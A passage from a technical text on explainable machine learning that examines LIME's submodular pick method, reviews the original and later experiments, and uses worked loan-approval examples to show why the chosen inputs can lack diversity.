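Giving every super-pixel in every photograph its own column would avoid the confusion, but then no two photographs would share a feature. Choosing one photograph would never reduce the gain from choosing another, so the method would rank photographs by the sum of the square roots of their weights. That ranking favours photographs whose weight is spread over many super-pixels. A total weight of 1 adds 2 to the coverage if it is spread evenly over four super-pixels (4 × √0.25), and 10 if spread evenly over 100 (100 × √0.01).

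Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring something comparable across images, such as color histograms, which record how much of each color a super-pixel contains. They leave the details to future work. SubmodularPick does not handle images either, because it builds its columns from feature names and super-pixels have none.

Janušauskas (2019), in *Vaizdų apdorojimui skirtų giliųjų neuroninių tinklų interpretavimas nuo modelio nepriklausomais metodais*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, addresses this by clustering the super-pixels so that similar ones share a column. The thesis also proposes replacing the coverage function, because the original caused problems on images. The picks then depend on which super-pixels count as similar. If the clusters reflect only colour, snow and a white dog's fur may end up in the same column, and a photograph of one would cover the other. Images that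 line up, such as brain scans, do not need clustering, because a fixed grid gives each column the same position in every image.

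## What the original experiments showed about the chosen set

In three experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with random pick, which draws the B inputs at random. A simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers in one experiment, and real people had the same task in another. In the third, people tried to improve a poor classifier by deleting words.

### A simulated choice between two classifiers

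The simulated experiment used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which a classifier labels as positive or negative. For each product type, Ribeiro and colleagues set aside 1,280 reviews for training, 320 for validation (the data a developer uses to compare models) and 400 for testing. They added ten artificial features that act like misleading words. Each feature helps to predict the class in the training and validation reviews, where it appears in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but is useless in the test reviews, where it appears in 10% of both.

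Next, they trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. One review is about 0.3% of the validation set, so the two forests in a pair must have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly. On the test set, the better forest got at least 20 more reviews right, but a developer who had only the validation accuracy would have to guess which forest that was.

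The simulated user is a fixed rule with three steps:

1. Mark as untrustworthy every artificial feature that appears in the B explanations.
2. Count the validation predictions that depend on the marked features. With LIME, a prediction counts if removing those features changes the surrogate's predicted class. For example, if the surrogate gives a probability of 0.58 for "positive" and a marked feature contributes 0.12 of it, removing the feature leaves 0.46 and the class changes.
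3. Choose the forest with fewer such predictions.

The choice of explanations matters because users can't mark an artificial feature that never appears in them. Suppose that forest P relies on eight artificial features and forest Q on three. If the explanations contain all eleven, the user might count 45 untrustworthy predictions for P and 20 for Q, and would correctly choose Q. If they contain only one of P's features but all three of Q's, the counts might be 12 and 20, and the user would choose P, the worse forest.

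Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than any other combination of explainer and picking method. Its lead over LIME with random pick was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a greedy explainer, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the predicted class changes. It did worse than LIME under either picking method.

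The gain from submodular pick is large at small budgets because a few random reviews miss many of the artificial features. If the classes are equally common, each artificial feature appears in about 15% of the validation reviews. Six random reviews then have a 62% chance of including any given feature, and on average they can expose at most about six of the ten. Submodular pick can instead select reviews that contain several artificial features. If the features occur independently, between 15 and 21 of the 320 reviews should contain four or more, and a few of those could expose nearly all ten. With a budget of twenty, random reviews have a 96% chance of including any given feature, so submodular pick can improve on them only slightly.

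Unlike a person, this simulated user recognises every artificial feature, and in the second step it uses explanations of all 320 validation predictions, although it has "read" only B of them. The way of picking can therefore affect the result only through which artificial features appear in the chosen explanations. Feature coverage measures something very similar, so the experiment favoured submodular pick. The result was still not guaranteed, because feature coverage also counts thousands of ordinary words, and the procedure could have used its B picks to cover those.

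### The same choice made by people

In their first experiment with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used the two newsgroups classifiers described at the start. The original was more accurate on the held-out posts, while the version trained without many of the misleading words was more accurate on outside web pages.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant read six posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, each at most six words long, then said which classifier would do better in the real world and why. To choose posts for both classifiers, the researchers changed submodular pick slightly so that it alternated between the two sets of explanations.

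The experiment had four conditions with 100 users each, combining either LIME or the greedy explainer with either submodular or random pick. Madsen and colleagues report that LIME's success rate was 89% with submodular pick and 75% with random pick. The greedy explainer also did better with submodular pick, so the benefit of choosing the posts carefully didn't depend on LIME. Its success rate was below LIME's with both pick methods.

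Submodular pick reduced the number of wrong choices from 25 in 100 to 11 in 100. The advantage is probably real, but with groups of this size, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24 percentage points.

The advantage was also measured for only one pair of classifiers on one dataset. Submodular pick always chooses the same posts from the same explanation matrix, so the 100 people in that condition may all have read the same six posts. Recruiting more people would give a more precise success rate for those posts, but would not show how well submodular pick chooses posts for another classifier.

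Random pick did well partly because the flaw was common. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the held-out posts, so there is about a 74% chance that at least one of six random posts contains it. Other header words and the names of prolific posters gave participants further chances to notice a problem. Most participants said they chose one classifier because it clearly used more meaningful words. A few were confused and chose for arbitrary reasons.

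### Removing misleading words

In the other experiment with people, participants tried to repair the original newsgroups classifier. Each one read ten posts, each with an explanation showing ten words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. They judged the words only by their meaning and did not know that the researchers would test the result on web pages.

Ten people took part in the first round. For each person, Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked, producing ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five more people, which led to 50 classifiers, and repeated this to get 250. A round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a much better classifier in just under 11 minutes of work.

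Accuracy on the web pages rose as participants removed words, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random pick. By the end, participants had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. When the first person in a sequence chose badly, later participants tended to correct the result. Participants also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words removed with submodular pick, 174 were selected by at least half of the participants and 68 by all of them.

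The higher number of deletions is weak evidence on its own. Over three rounds of ten posts with ten words each, a sequence of participants sees at most 300 different words. Random posts often repeat words, which leaves fewer to delete. Submodular pick avoids such repetition, so its participants would probably have deleted more words even if their judgment had been no better. The count also includes any words that participants were wrong to delete.

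The accuracy on the web pages is much better evidence, because deleting useful words should lower it. This experiment is also the most realistic of the three, since a developer more often has one flawed model to repair than two finished ones to compare. But all 250 final classifiers started from the same classifier and built on the choices of the first ten people, so they are not independent results.

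### Common flaws that anyone can recognise

In all three experiments, the task was to find words or features that the model should not have been using. Once a user has seen one of these, a second example of it adds little. Feature coverage likewise counts each feature only once. The experiments therefore show that submodular pick is good at the task it was designed for, but they are much weaker evidence that the chosen inputs represent the model in other respects.

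None of the three experiments included a flaw where a word is reasonable evidence in some inputs but the classifier misuses it in others. For example, a classifier might treat "unpredictable" as praise in every kind of review, which makes sense for a film's plot but not for a car's brakes. Once submodular pick has chosen a film review with this word, the word would add nothing to the value of picking a car review. The reader would see a sensible explanation for the film review and could easily miss the error.

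The artificial features and the header words were also frequent flaws. If LIME gives a misleading word a weight of 0.14 wherever it occurs, and the word occurs in 200 of 1,000 posts, its global importance is √28, or about 5.3. If the word occurs in only ten posts, its importance is about 1.2, and submodular pick may use a budget of six posts to cover more common words instead. Random pick would also probably miss the word, since six random posts have only a 6% chance of including it. The experiments do not show which method is better at finding rare flaws.

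Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure how much the chosen inputs differed in their values or predictions, and participants could succeed without that variety. Nearly all the posts containing the word "Posting" came from the atheism group, so six posts from that group could be enough to discredit the classifier. The participant would then choose correctly but know nothing about how the classifier treats posts on Christianity.

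Madsen and colleagues distinguish testing whether an explanation helps people from testing whether it accurately reflects the model. They count the choice between the newsgroups classifiers as the first kind of test. They also note that an algorithm for selecting explanations needs its own validation, even when each explanation is known to be accurate.

All the experiments on selection in the 2016 paper used text. The paper also includes an experiment with photographs, but the researchers chose the photographs themselves. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten new pictures to 27 graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of them mentioned the snow or the background as something the classifier might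 use, and 25 did afterwards.

The choice of pictures probably helped. The pictures included a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. Both predictions matched the background rather than the animal, so these mistakes are very informative even without explanations. Submodular pick is not designed to select such mistakes, because it does not use the correct labels and chooses inputs only by the features in their explanations.

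### Later tests of the selection

The closest later test with people, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), found no advantage for submodular pick. The researchers wanted to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews. Their data had 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 written by people paid to imagine a stay. A linear classifier told them apart with 86.3% accuracy, but people find this very hard.

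Some participants first studied ten example reviews. For each one, they guessed whether it was genuine, then saw the answer, the classifier's prediction and the ten most important words. Lai and colleagues chose the examples at random, by submodular pick, or by a method based on spaced repetition, which repeats important patterns at intervals. Other participants read a list of guidelines instead. All participants then judged new reviews.

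Without further help, accuracy after training was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and no type of training had a statistically significant advantage over another. The choice of examples may still have made a difference, but a gain as large as the 14 points in the 2016 experiment would be surprising in a group that scored about ten points above chance.

The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Participants who saw "Posting" in an explanation could tell at once that something was wrong. In the hotel reviews, the classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, since people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. A participant has to notice, believe and remember this pattern, then apply it to a new review. Seeing a wider range of words may not help much with that, and could even make each one harder to remember. The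 poor result was not due to errors in the explanations, because the highlighted words came directly from the linear classifier's coefficients, without a surrogate.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports another study with fake hotel reviews. The study had 100 participants, 25 for each of four explanation methods, and used submodular pick to choose ten training examples per method. Among participants who saw explanations of a support vector machine, the average score was 5.68 out of 10 before training and 5.12 afterwards. It rose to 6.56 when they could also see the explanations during the test. Every group trained on examples from submodular pick, so the study did not test whether random examples would have been better or worse.

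No later user study appears to have repeated the original choice between two classifiers with both submodular pick and random pick. *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* (2019) reused the simulated experiment with ten artificial features, but to compare its own explainer with LIME. The two were about equally accurate, with LIME slightly behind when there were few explanations and slightly ahead when there were many.

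*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers who introduced LIME, provides some evidence from tabular data, without human participants. It compared submodular and random pick on census income data and hospital readmission data, using a classifier made of 400 decision trees as the black box. Coverage was the share of validation inputs to which at least one chosen explanation applied, and precision was how often the explanations gave the black box's prediction for those inputs. At the same precision, submodular pick greatly increased coverage. Here too the procedure did well on the quantity it was set to maximise, which in this version was the explanations' coverage of the data.

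Ahuja and colleagues measured the distances between the chosen inputs, which the 2016 experiments had not done. In their comparison, four inputs chosen by submodular pick had more varied predictions than four random inputs, but feature values that were closer together.

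## Why the chosen inputs may lack diversity

Submodular pick compares inputs only by the features in their explanations. Feature coverage depends on which entries of the explanation matrix W are non-zero and on the column sums of W. The formula doesn't include predictions or the distance between inputs, so the procedure would pick the same rows if every input and prediction changed but W stayed the same.

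W doesn't determine the predictions either. A linear surrogate's prediction depends on its intercept, its weights and the values it receives, and W keeps only the absolute weights. In the earlier loan example, Ruth and Jan have the same weights and intercept, but their incomes of 60 and 12 thousand lead to predictions of 0.80 and 0.32. With text, every word in the explained input has the value 1, but the intercepts can differ. Two reviews could therefore have the same words with the same weights and still get predictions of 0.9 and 0.4. If each feature has a single column, then after one input from such a pair is chosen, adding the other doesn't increase coverage.

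### Two approvals and no refusal

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a lender should approve an applicant. It uses four numeric features, f1 to f4, each on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME explains each prediction with two of these features, without dividing their values into ranges. A positive weight counts towards approval and a negative weight against it.

| Applicant | Values of f1, f2, f3, f4 | Prediction | Weights in the explanation |
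|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (approved) | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.92 | f1 0.4, f2 0.4 |
| a2 (approved) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.90 | f3 0.4, f4 0.1 |
| d1 (refused) | 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.10 | f1 −0.1, f4 −0.1 |
| d2 (refused) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | f1 −0.1, f4 −0.1 |

In absolute values, the columns add up to 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Their square roots are the global importances: 0.775 for f1, 0.632 for f2, 0.632 for f3 and 0.548 for f4. The gains are then:

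| Applicant | Gain with nothing chosen | Gain after choosing a1 | Gain after choosing a1 and a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.407 | (chosen) | (chosen) |
| a2 | 1.180 | 1.180 | (chosen) |
| d1 | 1.322 | 0.548 | 0 |
| d2 | 1.322 | 0.548 | 0 |

With a budget of two, the procedure picks a1 and a2, which together cover all four features. But the two applicants are almost the same. Their predictions differ by 0.02, and the reader never sees a refusal. The straight-line distance between a1 and a2 is 0.14, compared with 1.00 between a1 and d2.

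Checking every possible pair would also lead to choosing a1 and a2, because no other pair covers every feature. The lack of diversity therefore does not result from the greedy procedure.

### Why the refusals add nothing

One cause is that W contains absolute values. The feature f1 counts towards approval for a1 and against it for d1, but both entries appear in the same column as positive numbers. Once a1 has covered f1, picking d1 adds no further coverage for that feature, even though d1 shows the opposite effect.

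If positive and negative weights had separate columns, d1 would still add 0.894 after a1 and a2, instead of nothing. But a2 would add 0.949 after a1, so d1 would be picked third. With a budget of two, the reader would still see only approvals.

Another cause is that a feature counts as fully covered if it has any non-zero weight in a chosen input's explanation. The feature f4 has half of the total weight in d1's explanation and a fifth in a2's, yet choosing a2 covers f4 completely. If f4 had no weight in a2's explanation, it would still be uncovered after two picks, and the third pick would be a refused applicant, with a gain of 0.447. Even a weight of 0.001 for f4 in a2's explanation would prevent that.

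The procedure also tends to pick inputs from whichever class has the larger weights. The features f2 and f3 appear only in approvals, and each gets an importance of 0.632 from a single weight of 0.4. The refusals have weights of 0.1, so a feature would need to appear in four of their explanations to reach the same importance. If a model's approvals depend on a few features with large weights and its refusals depend on many with small weights, the first picks will tend to be approvals.

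### When the gains run out

With a budget of three, the last pick in the example is between d1 and d2, and neither adds any coverage. Once the picks cover every feature, all remaining candidates add zero coverage and are therefore tied.

How soon coverage saturates depends on the number of features. The Python library apricot, which selects subsets of data, has a similar function that counts how many features appear in at least one chosen example. Schreiber warns in *Source code for apricot.functions.maxCoverage* that this function will probably saturate fairly quickly for large selections unless there are also many features. Text has thousands of features, but tables often have only ten or twenty.

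In the extreme case, a table's numeric features are not divided into ranges and the limit K equals the number of features. Ridge regression almost never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every explanation has a non-zero weight for every feature. The first pick is arbitrary because all the candidates start with the same gain, and later picks are arbitrary because the first already covers every feature. SubmodularPick defaults to ten features per explanation, so this affects any table with up to ten numeric features if the user turns the ranges off.

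When candidates tie, their order decides which inputs the reader sees. The published algorithm has no rule for ties. The library's code goes through the candidates in turn and replaces its current best whenever another is at least as good, so the last of the tied candidates is chosen. By default, the class draws its candidates in random order, which makes these picks equivalent to random ones. But if the user has it explain the full dataset, it keeps the order of the rows and picks from the end of the file. If the file lists all the refused applicants before the approved ones, every pick could be an approved applicant.

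An example in the LIME library shows a partial version of the problem. It picks five explanations from 20 candidates in the Boston housing data, which describes areas of the city by 13 features. Eleven features are numeric and have one column each, and the first pick covers them all. The other two, whether the area borders the river and an index of access to highways, are categorical. Together they have eight columns, one for each value that occurs among the candidates, so the other four picks depend entirely on these two features. In the first five explanations, the highway index has less than a thirtieth of the weight of the most influential feature, the share of lower-status residents.

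In another of the library's examples, on measurements of iris flowers, the user requests explanations for all three classes at once. Each feature's weights for the three classes then cancel out when added together. In the first explanation, the weights for petal length are −0.082, −0.180 and 0.263. Rounding errors and the order of the candidates therefore determine the picks.

### How value ranges partly restore the spread

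With the library's default quartile ranges, each range has its own column, so the input values affect the selection indirectly. An applicant with a low income and one with a high income fill different columns, so choosing the first does not reduce what the second adds through income. If each explanation includes every feature, a candidate's gain is the total importance of its ranges that no earlier pick has covered. The selection therefore favours inputs that differ from the earlier picks in many features.

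Varied feature values often lead to varied predictions. In the earlier loan model, applicants aged 21 and over with incomes of 10, 27, 45 and 60 thousand get predictions of 0.30, 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80. Picking one applicant from each of the four income ranges would therefore show much of the model's output.

In the four-applicant example, ranges help only from the third pick onwards. Suppose each feature is split into two ranges at 0.5 and the weights stay the same. The refused applicants have low values of f1 and f4 and the approved applicants have high values, so the explanations for the two groups no longer share any column. The gains are the same as with separate columns for positive and negative weights, because both methods divide the columns in the same way in this example. The first two picks are still a1 and a2, but the third is certain to be a refusal.

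Ranges are also a crude measure of distance. If the income quartiles are 20, 35 and 55 thousand, incomes of 19 and 21 thousand are in different ranges, while 56 and 200 thousand are in the same one. Two applicants can be in different ranges for every feature and still have similar values.

The procedure also covers each range separately, without considering combinations. Ten features with four ranges each give 40 columns, and four picks can be enough to cover them all. But those ranges form more than a million combinations, and the model may treat some of them in unusual ways. The rule for young applicants with a guarantor applies to one such combination. Picking a 20-year-old without a guarantor and a 50-year-old with one would cover both features but not show how the model treats someone like Omar, who is 20 and has a guarantor.

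Finally, once the picks cover every range, which can happen after four, further picks still add no coverage, so they are as arbitrary as before.

### How unstable explanations change the picks

LIME's weights vary from run to run, so a second run can also pick different inputs. A small change in the weights can affect the selection more than any single explanation. If two features are about equally important, random variation decides which one appears in the explanation. This makes little difference to someone reading that explanation, because both weights are small. But when the selection method calculates coverage, the input goes from not covering the feature at all to covering it fully.

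Suppose in a second run, d1's explanation contains f3 instead of f4, again with a weight of −0.1, and nothing else changes. The importance of f3 rises to 0.707 and that of f4 falls to 0.447. The gain of d1 is now 0.775 + 0.707 = 1.482, which is more than a1's 1.407, so d1 is picked first. Next, a1 adds 0.632, while a2 and d2 would each add only 0.447. The picks are now d1 and a1, one refusal and one approval, because one small weight moved to another column.

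The new pair is more varied, but only by chance. It also covers less, at 2.114 out of a possible 2.561 (83%), while a1 and a2 would still have covered everything. Noise can make the picks more or less varied, so a varied set from one run does not mean the next run will produce one.

To check this, a user can run the procedure with several random seeds and count how many picks the runs share. Every run should use the same candidates, because a new sample would change the picks even if each candidate's explanation stayed the same. The check takes a lot of computation because every run explains every candidate again, but 100 candidates are enough to see whether the picks are stable.

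Averaging the explanations over several runs reduces the noise in the weights but can make the selection worse. A feature that appears in only one of ten runs has a non-zero average, so it counts as fully covered. To avoid this, the user would have to keep only the K largest weights in each averaged explanation before choosing inputs.

### A test of LIME's global importance

Submodular pick also depends on the global importances being a sensible guide to what matters in the model. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested this in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* and called their approach GALE. They note that the original LIME paper did not evaluate the importance formula separately, and that it is unclear how well the chosen inputs represent the model's global behaviour.

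Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the formula rests on two doubtful assumptions because it adds up absolute weights from all the explanations. The first is that a larger weight means a larger effect, even when the weights come from different explanations. But the size of a weight also depends on how many features the explanation has and on the prediction it explains. The second is that features that occur more often are more important. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 explanations, its importance is √9 = 3. If "goalie" has a weight of 0.3 in 20 explanations, its importance is √6, or about 2.4, although its weight in each explanation is 30 times as large.

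They tested the formula on two text classifiers:

- The first was a recurrent neural network that labelled sentences as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.85. The data had 3,000 sentences, 1,000 each from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.
- The second was a convolutional neural network that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into all 20 topics with an accuracy of around 0.75.

They used LIME to explain the predictions for a separate set of test texts and ranked all the words by global importance. They then deleted words from each test text in ranked order, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per newsgroup post, and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. A good ranking should produce a large drop early.

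The score is the average drop in probability over all steps, including step zero, and all texts. For example, if the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 without the top word and 0.5 without the top two, the drops are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The score after two deletions is their average, 0.17. For comparison, the researchers also deleted words in random order and averaged the results over five runs.

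LIME's global importance scored only slightly higher than random deletion on both tasks, though the results are given as curves rather than exact figures. At the start, LIME's curve rose no more steeply than the random one, so the highest-ranked words affected the predictions no more than average words did. Van der Linden and colleagues found common words and punctuation marks among the ten highest-ranked words for each newsgroup topic, alongside words that distinguish the topic.

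Two other formulas did better on both tasks, and their curves rose much more steeply at the start. The first averages a word's absolute weight over the explanations in which it appears, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.3 for "goalie". The second multiplies LIME's importance by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the word's weight is concentrated in one class and close to 0 if it is spread over many. The average did slightly better on the sentences, and the class-based formula did better on the newsgroup posts, where there are many classes to distinguish.

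The square root never changes the order of the words, so a plain sum would have produced the same ranking and score.

The test is good evidence that the importances poorly rank what matters to these two classifiers, but it is weaker evidence against the picks. A word that appears in every explanation adds the same amount to every candidate's gain in the first round and nothing in later rounds, so it does not affect the selection. A limit of six or ten words per explanation would also exclude many words with tiny weights. The harm comes mainly from words that appear in a moderate number of explanations. A word with a weight of 0.02 in 300 of 1,000 explanations has the same importance as "goalie", so the procedure gives equal priority to showing either word.

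Van der Linden and colleagues compared rankings but did not run submodular pick with the other formulas. Using the average in submodular pick could cause a different problem, because a word that appears in only one explanation, with a weight of 0.5, would count for more than "goalie". A few odd words could then determine the first picks.

### Measuring the diversity of a chosen set

A user can measure how varied the picks are without calling the black box again, because LIME has already recorded its prediction for every candidate. Three measurements are useful:

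1. **The distances between the picks.** For a table, the user first puts the features on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. Otherwise, an income in dollars would swamp an age in years.
2. **The distance from each data point to its nearest pick.** The average shows how well the picks represent the data as a whole, and the largest distances show which points they represent worst.
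3. **The spread of the predictions.** This includes the range or standard deviation of the predicted probabilities and the number of picks from each predicted class.

The first two measurements can disagree. max-div's *apricot-select*, a documentation page that compares selection tools, distinguishes between choosing items that are far apart and ensuring that every unchosen item is close to a chosen one. According to the page, a selection that does well on one of these goals often does well on the other, but not always.

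Picks can be far apart because they are unusual inputs, which are far from everything else. *Submodlib* (2022), which presents a library for this kind of selection, demonstrates this on points in a plane. Maximising the sum of the distances between picks selected remote corner points first and later an outlier, while rewarding having a pick close to every point produced a representative set. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern that methods can favour outliers when they choose training examples for both their influence on a prediction and their diversity. If the picks are far apart and most of the data is also far from any pick, the picks are probably outliers.

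None of these numbers means much alone, so the user needs to compare them with random picks. The simplest way is to draw 1,000 random sets of the same size from the same candidates and measure each one. If 950 of them have larger distances between the picks than the submodular set, the submodular set is unusually concentrated. In the four-applicant example there are only six possible pairs, so the average for random picks is exact:

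| Chosen pair | Distance between the picks | Average distance from the other two applicants to the nearest pick | Difference in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 (submodular pick) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Average of all six pairs | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| a2 and d2 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Of the six possible pairs, the submodular pair is the least diverse by both distances and tied for the least diverse in predictions. A random pair would include both an approval and a refusal two-thirds of the time.

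Comparing with random picks also prevents false alarms. If 30% of applicants are refused, five random picks have a 17% chance of including no refusal, so five approvals from submodular pick are not very surprising. With ten picks the chance is only 3%, so ten approvals would suggest that submodular pick favours approvals.

### Claims and measurements in the literature

Researchers disagree about whether the chosen inputs are diverse, mostly without having measured it. Ahuja and colleagues argue that submodular pick is meant to choose inputs with varied feature importances, but that these inputs may still have similar feature values or predictions. This follows from the formula without an experiment, but it shows only that the problem can occur.

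In contrast, *GraphLIME* (2020), which adapts LIME to neural networks for graph data, describes submodular pick as a way to avoid showing users similar instances, and presents feature coverage as the reason the chosen instances are diverse. The four applicants are a counterexample, since a1 and a2 cover every feature but are nearly identical.

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the explanations of the inputs chosen by submodular pick as representative of the feature space. It illustrates the method with six explanations for the three species in the iris data. Six flowers picked at random would include all three species about three-quarters of the time, so this example cannot show that the method produces the variety.

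Published measurements are scarce. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Ahuja and colleagues used a random forest that predicts house prices in the Boston data, which has 506 rows. They averaged the results for random sets of four inputs over ten runs. For each pick they measured the distance to the nearest other pick, then took the average:

| Selection | Feature values | Predictions | Feature importances |
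|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | 3.20 | 4.38 | 0.63 |
| Random | 3.75 | 3.87 | 0.60 |

The submodular picks were 15% closer together than the random ones in their feature values, which supports half of the criticism. But their predictions were 13% further apart, so submodular pick did not reduce the variety of outputs on this dataset. The average gap in predicted price to the nearest pick was about $4,400, compared with $3,900 for random picks. Neither is large compared with the $10,000 gaps between four picks evenly spaced from $10,000 to $40,000.

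The result for feature importances is the most surprising, because submodular pick chooses inputs for their explanations, yet its explanations were only 5% further apart than those of random inputs. With 13 features, a few picks may cover them all, which would leave little basis for choosing between the remaining candidates. If each feature had one column, the picks would be close to random, and all three differences could be due to chance.

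This is one selection from one dataset, and Ahuja and colleagues do not report how much the ten random sets varied. The measure can also understate how spread out a set is. If four picks form two close pairs at opposite ends of the data, each pick has a near neighbour, so the score is low even though the set as a whole is spread out. Also reporting the average over all pairs would have shown this.

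### When similar inputs are worth showing

A defender of submodular pick can reply that it was meant to find varied explanations, not varied inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the pick step should choose a diverse and representative set of explanations, and they want to avoid showing similar ones. By that standard, a1 and a2 are a good choice because their explanations share no features, even though their values and predictions are almost the same. A reader who sees both learns that the model can approve an applicant because of f1 and f2 or because of f3. Choosing d1 and d2, which are five times as far apart, would show the same explanation twice.

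Two similar inputs with different explanations can also show where a model's rule changes. In the earlier loan example, Omar and Jan are a pair like this, on either side of the age limit. A method that kept the chosen inputs far apart in feature space would be unlikely to pick both.

This defence of picks with similar values is convincing only if their explanations really differ. To rule out sampling noise, the user can rerun LIME on both inputs with new seeds, then test the difference on the black box. For example, the user could lower f3 by the same amount in a1 and a2. If the explanations are right, a2's prediction should fall noticeably and a1's should barely change.

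The defence is weaker for predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues also want the chosen explanations to represent how the model behaves globally, and that behaviour includes refusals. Feature coverage also doesn't fully achieve variety in explanations, because it counts f1 the same way whether f1 helps or hurts an applicant. Someone who wants a list of the features the model uses may be satisfied with a1 and a2, but a lender who has to tell refused applicants the reason would need at least one explanation of a refusal.

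## Other selection methods and how they compare

Submodular pick shows the lender two nearly identical approvals because it chooses inputs only for the features their explanations cover. Other methods spread their picks across feature space or across groups of similar explanations, or choose surrogates that can reproduce the predictions for many inputs. Researchers have often compared a new method with submodular pick on the quantity that the new method maximises. The new method is likely to do well on that quantity, so results on other measures and from studies with people are more informative.

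### Covering the data within a radius

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, treat an explanation as valid only within a fixed radius of the input it explains. They define data coverage as the number of data points within that radius of at least one chosen input. Two nearly identical approvals would cover almost the same points, so choosing the second would add little coverage.

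Coverage alone could favour surrogates that reach many points but predict them badly. The method therefore also sets a minimum fidelity φ. Each chosen surrogate must give the same class as the black box for at least that share of the points it accounts for. Li and colleagues express the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, so that commercial software can solve it exactly. All the unknowns are 0 or 1:

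- w_i is 1 if the program chooses explanation i. At most B of these can be 1.
- z_ij is 1 if explanation i accounts for point j. This requires w_i to be 1 and point j to lie within the radius of input i.
- y_j is 1 if at least one chosen explanation accounts for point j. The program maximises the sum of the y_j.

The minimum fidelity adds one condition for every explanation i:

Σ_j (m_ij − φ) · z_ij ≥ 0

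Here m_ij is 1 if surrogate i and the black box give point j the same class, and 0 otherwise. With φ = 0.9, each match adds 0.1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 0.9, so nine matches offset one mismatch.

The program does not force z_ij to be 1 for every point within the radius, so it can accept a surrogate that fails the minimum over the whole radius. Suppose the minimum is 0.9 and a surrogate matches the black box on 80 of the 100 points around it. The program can count the 80 matches and eight of the mismatches and ignore the other 12 points, which raises the share of matches to 80/88, or about 0.91. A user who wants the minimum to apply to the whole radius can discard the surrogates that fail it before selecting anything. The remaining task is an ordinary coverage problem, for which the greedy procedure keeps its 63% guarantee.

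Li and colleagues tested the integer program on data from 779 people, of whom 548 had Parkinson's disease or a similar condition. A random forest predicted either whether a person had Parkinson's or which of five groups they belonged to (four patterns of progression and one healthy group). The integer program covered more of the data than submodular pick at every budget. Its fidelity was about the same as that of the other methods for combining local explanations when φ was 0.5 or 0.7, and clearly higher when φ was 0.9. The fidelity result is more informative than the coverage result because submodular pick isn't designed to cover points within a radius.

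The program did less well against small decision trees fitted to the whole dataset. On the two-class task, it did not beat either kind of tree in fidelity or coverage. On the five-class task, its fidelity was about 0.9, compared with about 0.7 for the trees, but it covered only 40–50% of the data, while the trees covered all of it. The trees' fidelity may have been higher than 0.7 on the points the program covered, so a fair comparison would score both on those points.

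The other dataset came from 14 people aged 66 to 86 who wore a sensor while lying in bed, sitting on the bed or getting out of it. The program again covered more than submodular pick at every budget. It also had the highest fidelity of all the methods, slightly above that of one of the decision trees.

Part of the advantage may come from the explanations rather than the selection. Li and colleagues fit small decision trees to a few preselected features instead of using LIME's linear model. When they used LIME-type explanations in the same program, fidelity on the two-class task was roughly 4% lower.

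### Grouping similar explanations

Another approach sorts all the explanations into groups and shows one from each. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, call their version Global Attribution Mapping (GAM). It has four steps:

1. Take the absolute weights in each explanation and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
2. Measure how far each pair of explanations disagrees about the ranking of the features.
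3. Choose K explanations at random as centres, and assign every other explanation to the nearest one.
4. In each group, make the explanation with the smallest total distance to the others the new centre. Reassign, and repeat until nothing changes.

GAM shows the reader the K centres and the size of each group, which submodular pick doesn't provide. Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which feature A alone determined the class for 75% of the inputs and feature B alone determined it for the rest. GAM divided LIME's explanations of 2,000 inputs into a group of 1,436 (72%) dominated by A and a group of 564 (28%) dominated by B. On the iris data, its three groups matched the three species with one exception, so the centres covered every class.

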